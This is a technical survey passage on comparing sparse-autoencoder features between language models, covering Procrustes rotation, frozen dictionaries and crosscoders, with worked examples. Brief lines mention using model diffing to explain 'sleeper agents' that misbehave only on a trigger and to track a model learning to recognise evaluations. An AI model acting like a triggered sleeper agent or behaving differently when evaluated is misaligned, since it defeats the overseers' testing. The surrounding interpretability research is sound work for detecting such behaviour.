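Procrustes alignment finds the rotation that best maps one model's activations onto the other's. The analyst runs both models on the same text and records the activation at one layer for every token. This gives a matrix A for the old model and a matrix B for the new one, each with a row for every token and a column for every dimension. After subtracting the mean from each column, the analyst looks for the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

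‖BR − A‖_F

where the subscript F stands for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. There is an exact solution. A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition, gives BᵀA = UΣVᵀ, and then R = UVᵀ. To use the old SAE on the new model, the analyst multiplies the centred new activations by R and adds back the old mean. To compare dictionaries, the analyst multiplies each new latent direction, written as a row, by R before computing its cosine similarity with the old ones.

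R has many free values (about 131,000 for 512 dimensions), so it is safer to fit it on some of the data and test it on the rest. *Measured or Real?* (2026) did this with ResNet image classifiers trained from different seeds. For each output feature, it measured the correlation between the two networks' values across images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average correlation was 0.005 before alignment and 0.902 after. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average after alignment was about 0.81, whether the fit used a quarter or three-quarters of the test images.

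These correlations are good evidence that an orthogonal map can align separately trained networks, because they require agreement image by image. But some of that agreement may reflect only the image's class, especially with just ten classes. The features also come just after a ReLU, so they can't be negative. A general rotation would usually produce negative values, so R may partly be reordering one network's units to match the other's. Residual stream activations can be negative, so this constraint doesn't apply to them.

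The fit can also spread one feature's movement over its neighbours. Suppose blue has turned 60 degrees towards square, square has not moved, and both occur equally often. The best rotation turns the space back by 30 degrees, half of blue's turn. Blue then appears to have turned 30 degrees towards square, and square 30 degrees towards blue. Both have a cosine similarity of 0.87 with their old directions, so both count as old at a threshold of 0.7. Without alignment, blue has a similarity of 0.5 and counts as new. The inner product between blue and square is 0.87 with or without alignment.

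In a real layer, thousands of unchanged features would keep the fitted rotation close to the identity, so only blue would appear to have turned. However, Procrustes gives the most weight to directions along which the activations vary most, so a few strong features can still skew the rotation. It seems sensible to fit R on general text rather than on the task the model has just learned, since otherwise the fit may absorb part of the change the analyst is looking for.

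### Nine models and one dictionary

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports the most direct test of whole-space rotation in language models. McCann compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a six-layer model with 512 dimensions, trained with different random seeds. McCann fitted an SAE to one copy and applied it to the activations of the others. The average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative from the middle of the network onwards. A negative value means the reconstruction is worse than always guessing the average activation.

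After one Procrustes rotation per model pair and layer, the same SAE's explained variance was between 0.85 and 0.99. McCann also trained two-layer transformers, with about 104,000 parameters each, to track nested brackets. In these toy models, explained variance at every layer past the input was again negative before rotation and between 0.976 and 0.990 after it.

McCann concludes that separately trained models have the same features "up to rotation". If so, comparing their dictionaries would be meaningless without alignment and easy with it. The recovery in reconstruction is large in all the pairs, but it is much weaker evidence for identical features than it looks.

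McCann also ran the toy model's SAE on random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, which means the noise varied by the same amount in every direction. The noise contained no bracket features, yet the SAE reconstructed it with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. McCann uses this result to show how poorly the SAE reconstructs the unrotated activations. It also means that a rotation could restore most of the reconstruction just by aligning the directions of greatest variation. The scores after rotation are barely higher than those for noise, and McCann gives no noise baseline for Pythia.

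*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves that reconstruction can't identify individual features in a linear autoencoder whose decoder W has orthonormal columns. Replacing W with WQ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, mixes the latents but leaves every reconstruction unchanged, because WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ. A sparsity penalty would normally favour some mixtures over others.

Some of the recovery may come from centring rather than rotation. The Procrustes fit centres both sets of activations, so it also corrects any difference between the two models' average activations. Repeating the experiment with only the mean corrected would show how much of the failure remains without rotation.

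### Whether the same latents fire

McCann's more demanding test checks whether a latent fires on the same tokens in both models. One SAE encodes the same text twice, once from each model's activations, and the score is the correlation between a latent's two sets of values. On Pythia, the average correlation rose from 0.01–0.08 before rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it, depending on the layer. After rotation, 15% to 51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5.

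This is a real improvement, and it would be hard to explain if the two spaces had nothing in common. McCann interprets it as a dominant rotation with a small residual, but the residual seems larger than that, since a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the variance. In at least one layer, about 85% of latents had correlations below 0.5. An analyst who compared circuits using this alignment would find many latents firing on different tokens, and wouldn't know whether the features had rotated relative to one another or were missing from one of the models.

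Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs from different seeds and found that unstable latents often reflected low-dimensional subspaces that every run recovered, although the individual directions within those subspaces differed from run to run. A rotation could therefore align such a subspace and restore reconstruction without matching its individual latents.

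### The decoder cosines

The preprint's explanation does not fit one of its results. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia copy and compared the decoder directions without rotating them. In the intermediate layers, at least 99% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the best-match similarity averaged between 0.91 and 0.93. McCann describes the decoders as aligned and the encoders as reading from a rotated frame.

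But an SAE's decoder has to rebuild the activations of its own model. If one model's activations are a rotated version of the other's, its decoder directions should be rotated too. McCann found that the fitted rotations were indistinguishable from random ones, and under a random rotation the matches should be very poor. The best cosine similarity between a random direction and any of m others in n dimensions is, on average, at most about

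√(2 ln m / n)

For the 4,096 latents and 512 dimensions here, that is 0.18, so an average of 0.91 needs another explanation.

The most obvious possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random values. If their decoder directions moved little during training, as in the experiments that Shi and colleagues cite, they would still resemble one another regardless of what the models had learned. SAEs that start from different values can agree much less. Paulo and Belrose (2026, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed for their starting weights. With 131,000 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, SAEs with different seeds shared only 30% of their latents.

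McCann's paper does not state how the SAEs were initialised. A shared initialisation would not affect the reconstruction scores, but it would make the cosines weak evidence about the networks. The code is public, so anyone who wants to use the cosines can check it for a shared seed. Matched latents that mostly have the same index in both dictionaries would also suggest a shared initialisation, and retraining with different seeds would show whether the cosines depend on it.

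On Pythia, the average Frobenius distance between R and the identity was 31.99, close to the √(2 × 512) = 32 expected for a random rotation. Models with different random starting weights should have unrelated axes, so R should look random. But a random-looking R doesn't show that the models' activations are related, because fitting R to two sets of activations with nothing in common would also give one. McCann's statistical test of the eigenvalues returned p ≈ 1.000, which isn't decisive either. The eigenvalues of a random rotation are spread more evenly than independent draws, so this test is almost bound to give a high p-value.

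### One model at two points in training

The relevant comparison for studying further training is between two checkpoints of one model. McCann compared layer 3 of Pythia-70m at step 3,000 and at the final step, 143,000. An SAE had an explained variance of 0.907 on the checkpoint it was trained on and −0.86 on the other. Aligning the activations with a rotation raised the second figure to 0.73. That still leaves almost three times as much variance unexplained as on the SAE's own checkpoint. The remaining gap could come from features that turned relative to one another, new features, or changes in scale, none of which a rotation can correct.

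The distance between R and the identity was 16.81. Expanding the square shows how far a typical direction turned:

‖R − I‖² = 2n − 2 tr R

Here tr R, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of R. Divided by n, it gives the average cosine similarity between a direction and its rotated version. So

tr R / n = 1 − 16.81² / (2 × 512) ≈ 0.72

The average direction turned by about 44 degrees. This is half the distance of a random rotation, though McCann incorrectly describes it as half the volume of the space of rotations.

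A similarity of 0.72 is just above the common matching threshold of 0.7. An analyst who matched the two checkpoints without alignment would count a typical feature as old with a threshold of 0.7 but as new with 0.75. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, chose 0.7 because it excluded over 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder directions matched them to different partners. That makes sense when both SAEs describe one network, but it doesn't take into account how far features drift during training.

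The average may also hide large differences between features. A rotation that left 370 dimensions unchanged and turned the other 142 by 90 degrees would have almost the same distance from the identity. Features in the unchanged dimensions would match perfectly, and the rest would not match at all.

This measure can also overstate how far the space has rotated, as it did in the toy model. McCann compared checkpoints at steps 30,000 and 58,000, and at the input embedding the distance was 10.4, close to the 11.3 expected of a random rotation in 64 dimensions. Yet the old SAE worked well without any rotation, with an explained variance of at least 0.90, so the space cannot have turned almost at random.

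A likely reason is that the activations do not constrain the fit in dimensions they do not use. The toy model's inputs consist of nine meaningful tokens and six positional values, so they span at most 15 of the 64 dimensions. If R left those 15 unchanged and rotated the other 49 at random, the distance would be √(2 × 49), or about 9.9. On Pythia, the failure of the unrotated SAE suggests that dimensions in use did change, but the 0.72 may also include changes in dimensions that hardly matter. The cosine similarity between each latent's direction and its rotated version would be more informative.

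In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post about the preprint, McCann calls this comparison "the most dubious part of the experiment" because it covers only one layer, one seed and one pair of checkpoints. McCann predicts that the result will extend to a monotonic curve (one that never reverses direction), with less rotation nearer the output.

### Other evidence from checkpoints

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, that feature directions move a great deal during pretraining. They followed features through 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models using a crosscoder, here a single dictionary trained on all the checkpoints at once, which gives each latent a separate direction at each checkpoint. In Pythia-160M, most features turned sharply around step 1,000, so that their directions before and after were nearly perpendicular. After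 that, they turned gradually and stayed noticeably similar to their earlier directions. McCann's pair begins at step 3,000, after the sharp turn, so its average similarity of 0.72 is consistent with these results.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, trained SAEs on successive checkpoints of Pythia-410M, starting each from the weights of the one before. They found that a latent's direction often kept drifting after its meaning had settled, which they describe as counter-intuitive. A rotation of the whole activation space could explain this, since every feature would change direction but keep its meaning. Features moving apart to reduce interference could also cause the drift, but that would be a real change in the network.

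Neither team aligned the space before comparing directions, so their results do not show whether the whole space rotated or the features moved relative to one another. Both teams already have what they need to find out. For features that persist from one checkpoint to the next, they could compute the cosine similarities among these features within each checkpoint, then compare the two sets. If the similarities stayed the same while the features all moved, the whole space rotated. If the similarities changed, the features moved relative to one another, and an analyst would have to examine the components that read them to find out whether the circuit changed too.

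## Reading both models with the original model's dictionary

Short fine-tuning usually leaves a model's coordinates close to the original model's, so an analyst can often skip the alignment and describe both models with one dictionary. The analyst trains an SAE on the original model, freezes it, and applies it to the fine-tuned model. Each latent then has the same direction in both models, so the analyst doesn't need to choose a matching threshold or train a second SAE, which might learn different latents. However, every latent comes from the original model, which biases the comparison towards finding that fine-tuning reused old features.

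### What a frozen dictionary can show

The analyst runs both models on the same text and passes their activations through the original model's SAE. For each token, this gives a reconstruction error and a code (the list of latent coefficients). If an old feature starts to fire on new kinds of input, its latent normally does too, and the change is visible in the codes.

A feature that the network learns in further training has no latent in the original model's dictionary. It can only appear as reconstruction error, an odd mixture of old latents, or both, depending on its direction. Suppose a layer has three dimensions, the original network represents blue along (1, 0, 0) and square along (0, 1, 0), and the SAE has one latent for each. Further training then adds a feature for stripes, and the analyst shows the new network a striped red circle, which is neither blue nor square.

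| Direction of "striped" | Blue latent | Square latent | Squared error | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | the dictionary lacks something |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | old features reused, with some loss |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | old features reused |

A real dictionary has many more latents than the layer has dimensions, so it can reconstruct part of almost any new direction. For example, if 65,536 latents point in random directions in a layer of 2,304 dimensions (the width of Gemma-2-2B), the 100 latents nearest to any new direction can together reconstruct about a third of its squared length. Trained latents are not random, so this is only a rough guide.

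The part of a new feature that the original dictionary's latents can't reconstruct adds to the error, but a rare feature barely changes the average error. If a new feature accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, missing it completely lowers the explained variance by only one percentage point. Measuring the error on tokens where the model uses its new ability is more sensitive than averaging over ordinary text.

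### Early transfer experiments

The first researchers to move SAEs between models mostly wanted to avoid training new ones. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models and applied each SAE to the other version. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat model predicted text about as well when its activations were replaced with the base SAE's reconstructions as when they were replaced with the chat SAE's.

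The transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual. It also failed on the fewer than 1% of tokens with very large activations, which Kissane and colleagues left out of most of their measurements. They concluded that the residual streams of base and chat models are often very similar. They also showed that training the Mistral SAE on another 5 million tokens made it about as good as a chat SAE trained on 800 million. But the SAE is then no longer frozen, so its latents may have changed.

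In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Kutsyk and colleagues (2024) tested two models fine-tuned for narrower purposes. For a sample of latents, they also measured the correlation between each latent's activations in the two models.

| Fine-tuned model | Cosine similarity of activations | Explained variance, before → after | Average correlation per latent |
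|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.965 | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.958 |
| Gemma-2B, Python code | 0.669 | 0.97 → −10.27 | 0.39 |

Even in the Gemma model, about 10% of the sampled latents had a correlation above 0.8, although Kutsyk and colleagues warned that this could be noise.

A commenter on the post suggested looking for latents that stop firing, as a sign that the fine-tuned model can no longer recognise the corresponding features. Kutsyk replied that one frozen SAE can't show this, because the model may have lost the feature or may now represent it along another direction, as when blue turned towards square. The reconstruction error doesn't reliably distinguish the two cases, because other latents may reconstruct a feature that has moved.

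The same problem arises when an analyst applies the fine-tuned model's SAE to the original model. If a latent does not activate, the feature may be new, or it may have had a different direction before fine-tuning. Kutsyk's remedy was to train an SAE on each model and match latents by the inputs that activate them. An unmatched latent would indicate a new feature only if the original model's SAE had found every feature that model represents, which he called "a pretty strong assumption".

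### The case for feature drift

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used frozen dictionaries to argue that fine-tuning recombines existing concepts instead of learning new ones. They compared base and chat versions of six models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. At three depths in each base model, they trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents, of which 100 could be active on any token.

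Moving from ordinary text to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%, so most of the loss came from the change of text. The base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models. The chat SAEs had seen only a quarter as much data, so the gap might be larger with equal amounts of data.

Galichin and colleagues then ran both versions of each model on the same text and selected the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. For these tokens, the Jaccard index between the two sets of active latents ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each set contains 100 latents, they share between 18 and 67.

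They considered two explanations for the low overlap. Either the base SAE represents the chat activations badly, or fine-tuning has changed which old features are active. They chose the second because reconstruction was only 7% to 9% worse.

But good reconstruction doesn't show that the latents are the right ones. Several of the same researchers demonstrated this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), using synthetic activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. TopK, the type used in *Feature Drift*, recovered 43%. On real language models, near-random SAEs like those that Shi and colleagues cite lost only about 6% of their reconstruction quality. A dictionary could therefore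 lose only 7% to 9% of its reconstruction quality and still lack many of the chat model's features.

Galichin and colleagues ran a second test on the tokens where the activations diverged. They divided the SAE's squared error on the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, and they took a value below 1 to mean that the old latents capture what is specific to the chat model.

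This test is easy to pass because it uses only tokens for which the distance is large. Two vectors of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have a squared distance of 0.2, so an SAE that misses 10% of the squared length scores 0.5. A ratio of 0.3 to 0.7 also means that the missing part is 30% to 70% as large as the entire difference between the models, so it could contain many new features. The SAE's error on the same tokens in the base model would show how much of the missing part was there before fine-tuning.

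### Rebuilding the refusal direction

The paper's case study supports reuse less strongly than its conclusion suggests. In the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues computed a refusal direction, the difference between the average activation on harmful instructions and the average on harmless ones. They picked the latents whose activity differed most between the two kinds of instruction and looked for the combination of them closest to the refusal direction.

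With 64 latents, the best mixture had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction. Squaring this gives 0.26, so the mixture missed about three-quarters of the direction's squared length. Interventions with the mixture still influenced whether the chat model refused.

A similarity of 0.51 is also close to what a random dictionary could achieve. Among 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the 64 nearest to any given direction can reconstruct it with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The comparison is fair because picking the latents whose average values differ most between harmful and harmless instructions tends to pick those nearest to the refusal direction. Before the TopK step, that difference equals the dot product of the latent's encoder direction with the refusal direction. With only eight latents, the measured similarity was 0.30, compared with about 0.22 for random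 directions, so a few trained latents fit better than chance.

When Galichin and colleagues picked 64 latents from the base model's activity instead, the similarity was only 0.34, and five latents were on both lists. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning repurposed a different set of old features. However, the refusal direction was an average over the chat model's activations, so latents picked from those activations should fit it better even if fine-tuning had not done this.

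Feature drift may still be right about much of fine-tuning. Galichin and colleagues cite other teams that found directions in base models for backtracking (returning to an earlier step of reasoning) and for misaligned personas, and found that fine-tuning amplified these directions. That evidence is more direct because the teams located particular directions in the base model.

### Similar activations, different codes

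Chopra also read both models with a frozen dictionary, but emphasized how much the codes changed. In this small single-author study, the original model was the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, and Chopra fine-tuned a fresh copy on each of four tasks. Chopra used published SAEs with 16,384, 65,536 or 262,144 latents. The figures below are for the largest SAE at layer 22 of the 26-layer model.

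| Task | Training examples | Cosine similarity of activations | Cosine similarity of codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The codes changed less in earlier layers. For sentence inference, their similarity was 0.874 at layer 7. The paper's introduction gives the lowest similarity as 0.509 instead of 0.557, without explaining the difference. Chopra reports that the similarity fell for each of the three dictionary sizes, but tabulates results only for the largest.

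Chopra concludes that the stable activations mask a large semantic change. This is partly plausible, because raw cosine similarity can hide such a change. Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and a perpendicular vector of length 1 that depends on the token. If training rotates the token-dependent vector by 53 degrees, its old and new versions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but the whole activations still have a similarity of 0.96. Chopra computed the similarities without subtracting the average activation. The SAE subtracts a constant before encoding, which can remove much of the shared vector and expose the change.

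### How a small shift changes the code

The codes can also exaggerate a change. Chopra's SAEs use JumpReLU, which keeps a latent's reading as its coefficient if the reading is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets the coefficient to zero. With a threshold of 1, a 4% drop in the reading, from 1.02 to 0.98, reduces the coefficient from 1.02 to 0.

Nearly parallel latents have a similar effect, and large dictionaries often contain them because of feature splitting. Suppose two latents lie in a plane, one 5 degrees above the horizontal and one 5 degrees below, and only the stronger can fire. An activation 1 degree above the horizontal fires the upper latent, and one 1 degree below fires the lower. The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.9994, but their codes share no active latents. In both cases the SAE's reconstruction misses only 0.5% of the activation's squared length.

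Old latents can replace one another even if training hasn't given any feature a new role. This is a third explanation for the low overlap that Galichin and colleagues found, and good reconstruction does not rule it out.

TopK SAEs, the type they used, are sensitive to small shifts because a latent fires only if it ranks among the k strongest. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on GPT-2 by paraphrasing the text without changing the model. Of the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1% switched off after the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Raising k from 32 to 128 also made rare latents less reliable, reducing how often they stayed active from 64.5% to 49.7%. Some of these latents presumably respond to exact wording and should switch off, but that would not explain why distance from the cutoff matters so much.

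JumpReLU SAEs are also affected. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, added compatible adjectives to a noun, for example turning "shovel" into "yellow shovel". This typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that had been active on the noun, although a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Among the lost latents that had also been active in earlier layers, about 80% in Gemma 3 270M had readings close to zero on the noun, so the model's activation had not moved strongly against them. Bolik and colleagues doubt that interference between overlapping directions explains the whole loss.

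Both experiments changed the text and kept the weights fixed. They show that many latents can switch off without any training, but not how much overlap to expect after fine-tuning. A random shift of the same size as the one caused by fine-tuning would be a better baseline, but neither Galichin and colleagues nor Chopra reports one.

The overlap can still reveal a difference that reconstruction misses. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) compares two ways of limiting how much fine-tuning changes CLIP, a model that relates images to text. With both methods, the original model's SAE left no more than 25% of the variance unexplained, but the overlap of latents was higher with the method that penalised adding or removing them.

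### Opposite conclusions from similar codes

Galichin and colleagues measured overlap and Chopra measured cosine similarity, but the results are roughly comparable. If all active latents were equally strong and their number stayed the same, Chopra's lowest similarity of 0.557 would mean that about 56% of them were shared. That would correspond to a Jaccard index of 0.39, within Galichin and colleagues' range.

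| | Galichin and colleagues | Chopra |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of activations | below 0.9 on the selected tokens | 0.96 or more on average |
| Similarity of codes | Jaccard index of 0.1 to 0.5 | cosine similarity as low as 0.557 |
| Loss of reconstruction | 7% to 9% | not reported |
| Conclusion | fine-tuning reuses old features | fine-tuning rewrites the representation |

The codes alone don't establish either conclusion. A changed code can mean that old features fire on new inputs, that features have changed direction, that new features are being represented as mixtures of old latents, or that some latents near their thresholds have switched on while others have switched off. The choice of measure also matters. In Kutsyk and colleagues' Mistral model, activations were about as similar to the original model's as in Chopra's sentence-inference model, but individual latents had an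 average correlation of 0.958, and Kutsyk and colleagues concluded that the SAE transferred well. Different layers, SAEs and texts may explain some of the contrast. A latent's correlation across tokens also depends mostly on where it fires strongly, so the correlation can stay high even when many weak activations appear or disappear.

Looking up what the changed latents represent doesn't settle the question either. Chopra pushed the original model's activations along the main direction in which fine-tuning had moved them, and listed the latents that switched on or off most often. For sentence inference at layer 22, four of the ten listed latents had descriptions related to computer code, which the task doesn't involve. Chopra regards such changes as collateral interference with unrelated features. But a new feature would look much the same in a frozen dictionary, just as stripes appeared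 as a mixture of blue and square. Telling the two apart requires a dictionary with room for features that only the fine-tuned model has, such as the crosscoders in Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

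## Training one dictionary on both models

Training a single dictionary on both models at once lets an analyst represent features that only the fine-tuned model has, without matching two separate dictionaries. The usual tool is the crosscoder, which gives every latent one direction in each model. But the way a crosscoder enforces sparsity affects which latents look new, and the original rule made many features look new that the base model already had.

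### Retraining the original dictionary

A simpler approach is to start from the original model's dictionary and keep training it. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a dictionary in stages, on the new text, on the new model and then on both, and flagged the latents whose directions rotated most. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so the analyst doesn't have to match latents between two dictionaries. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) cites this work for helping to explain "sleeper agents", models that misbehave only when a trigger appears.

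However, a large angle alone does not show why a latent turned. If the network's blue direction turns by 60 degrees, the blue latent has to turn with it. But a latent can also turn by 60 degrees because retraining has reassigned it from a rare old feature to a new one.

Most later studies of this kind, including Bricken's own, use crosscoders. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic also compared models in this way when developing its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5, to track how the model came to recognise evaluations during training.

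### Two directions for every latent

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024. Let x be the original model's activation on a token, and y the fine-tuned model's activation on the same token at the same layer. The crosscoder computes one coefficient for each latent from both activations:

f_j = ReLU(p_j · x + q_j · y + c_j)

It then uses the same coefficients to rebuild both:

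x̂ = Σⱼ f_j a_j + a₀  
ŷ = Σⱼ f_j b_j + b₀

Here a_j is latent j's direction in the original model and b_j is its direction in the fine-tuned model. These directions can have any length. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty with weight μ:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + μ Σⱼ f_j (‖a_j‖ + ‖b_j‖)

A crosscoder pairs features by when they fire, even if their directions differ. In the earlier example where blue's direction turned by 30 degrees, one latent can have a = (1, 0) and b = (0.87, 0.5). Blue then counts as one feature whatever the angle, so the analyst doesn't need a rotation or a matching threshold.

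To sort the latents, the analyst compares the lengths of the two directions. Minder and colleagues use the relative norm

Δ_j = ½ (1 + (‖b_j‖ − ‖a_j‖) / max(‖a_j‖, ‖b_j‖))

| Relative norm | Label | What it means for the lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | original-only | b is at most a fifth as long as a |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | shared | the shorter is at least 80% as long as the longer |
| 0.9 to 1 | new-only | a is at most a fifth as long as b |

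Latents with values in between have no label. Other papers use the simpler ratio ‖b‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖b‖). A latent at Minder and colleagues' cut-off of 0.9 scores 0.83 on that ratio, so a cut-off of 0.9 is stricter in those papers.

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions. It had 53,569 shared latents, 1,437 original-only and 3,176 new-only. They identified two ways the penalty could produce new-only latents without any new feature, so the count of 3,176 may overstate how many features chat training created.

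### How the penalty erases an old direction

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature lies along the same direction in both models, with strength s in the original. If the crosscoder rebuilds a strength of u for the original model, that model's part of the loss is

(s − u)² + μu

This is smallest at u = s − μ/2, or at zero if s is less than μ/2. So if the feature is weak enough in the original model, the penalty removes it completely from that model's reconstruction.

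With μ = 0.6, for example, a feature might have strength 0.3 in the original model and 1 in the fine-tuned model. The crosscoder reconstructs it with strengths 0 and 0.7, so the relative norm is 1 and the latent is classified as new-only. The true strengths would give 0.85, which is below the cut-off. Training that only strengthened an old feature can therefore appear to have created it. The original model's version of the feature ends up in the reconstruction error.

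### One feature or two

The other problem is latent decoupling, in which a new-only latent stands for something that other latents already represent in the original model. It can happen even when the feature has not changed at all. Suppose that blue lies along (1, 0) with strength 1 in both models. The crosscoder can use one shared latent, with a = b = (1, 0). It can also split blue into an original-only latent, with a = (1, 0) and b = 0, and a new-only latent, with a = 0 and b = (1, 0). Both versions reconstruct both models exactly, and their penalties are equal:

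shared: μ(1 + 1) = 2μ  
split: μ(1 + 0) + μ(0 + 1) = 2μ

Suppose the original model represents blue only when given a blue picture, and fine-tuning makes the same direction active on the word "blue" as well. This is rerouting, because an old feature has gained a new input. Two latents are enough to describe this change, but there are two ways to divide the description between them.

| Latents | Penalty on a picture | Penalty on the word | Likely verdict |
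|---|---|---|---|
| a shared latent for pictures and a new-only latent for the word | 2μ | μ | rerouting, if the analyst notices that both point the same way |
| an original-only latent for pictures and a new-only latent for pictures and the word | 2μ | μ | new mechanism |

The loss is the same on every input under either verdict, so it doesn't favour the correct one. Other sparsity rules do favour one verdict over the other. If the analyst joined the two activations into one vector and trained an ordinary SAE on it, the penalty would depend on √(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²). On a picture, the penalty would then be 1.41μ for a shared latent and 2μ for a split pair.

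Decoupling can also use several old latents for the original model and one new latent for the fine-tuned model. For a blue square, using shared latents for blue and square gives a penalty of 4μ. Using those latents only for the original model, and a new-only latent along (1, 1) for the fine-tuned one, reduces the penalty to 2μ + 1.41μ = 3.41μ, even though the two models' activations are identical. A shared latent for "blue square" would reduce it further, to 2.83μ, but training does not always find the dictionary with the lowest penalty.

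Minder and colleagues found signs of decoupling in their Gemma crosscoder. In 109 pairs, an original-only latent and a new-only latent had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. Some pairs often fired together, as a split feature would. But about 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models represent the same concept in the same way but use it on different text.

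### Testing whether a latent is new

To detect both problems, they introduced latent scaling. For each new-only latent, they looked for the multiple β of its fine-tuned direction that best fits the original model's activations, keeping the latent's coefficients f(xᵢ) on each token:

β_old = Σᵢ f(xᵢ) (b · xᵢ) / (‖b‖² Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²)

They computed β_new in the same way from the fine-tuned model's activations and took the ratio ν = β_old / β_new. A ratio near 0 means the latent explains almost nothing in the original model, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both.

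In the example with pictures and words, suppose the new-only latent that covers both fires on 80 pictures and 20 words. Its direction is active in the original model on the 80 pictures, so ν is 0.8 and the test identifies it as an old feature. To find out why an old feature had been labeled new-only, Minder and colleagues repeated the calculation on two parts of the activations, the reconstruction and the reconstruction error. A high ratio in the reconstruction suggests decoupling, because other latents have supplied the feature, while a high ratio in the error suggests shrinkage.

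They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which ranks latents by f_j(‖a_j‖ + ‖b_j‖) across a batch of text and keeps the highest, an average of k per token. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a useful direction towards zero. A feature split across two latents also takes up two places for an input where a shared latent would take one, which breaks the tie in favour of the shared latent.

The table shows how many latents each crosscoder labelled new-only and how many of these survived, meaning that ν was not above 0.6.

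| Fine-tuned model | Original penalty: new-only → survived | BatchTopK: new-only → survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 → 1,044 | 134 → 133 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 → 1,232 | 97 → 84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 → 773 | 17 → 15 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 → 11 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning on reasoning | 59 → 1 | 0 |

With the original penalty, between half and nearly all of the apparently new latents failed the test. The BatchTopK latents also had a larger effect on the model's behaviour. Minder and colleagues fed the base model's activations into the chat model's later layers, then added latents back and measured how much this closed the gap to the chat model's normal predictions. They ranked 3,176 BatchTopK latents by relative norm. Over the first few tokens of a response, the top half closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the bottom half. With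 the original penalty, a high relative norm did not predict a larger effect.

Adding back all the latents of even the better crosscoder closed only 59% of the gap over whole responses, and its reconstruction error contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the latents did. Features in that error have no latent, so counts of latents leave them out.

### An old feature on new inputs

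A latent can pass all of these tests without being a new feature. In the example, the latent that fires only on the word "blue" has a ratio of zero because the original model never activates the latent's direction on that word. The latent therefore passes as specific to the fine-tuned model, even though its direction is the old blue direction.

A crosscoder can make an old feature look new. Both models share one coefficient per latent, so a latent cannot be active in one model and silent in the other on the same input. When an old feature fires on inputs where it used to be silent, the crosscoder needs another latent with a zero direction in the original model, and that latent looks like a new feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot separate newly learned latents from old ones with shifted activation patterns. A frozen dictionary tends to have the opposite problem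 of making new features look old.

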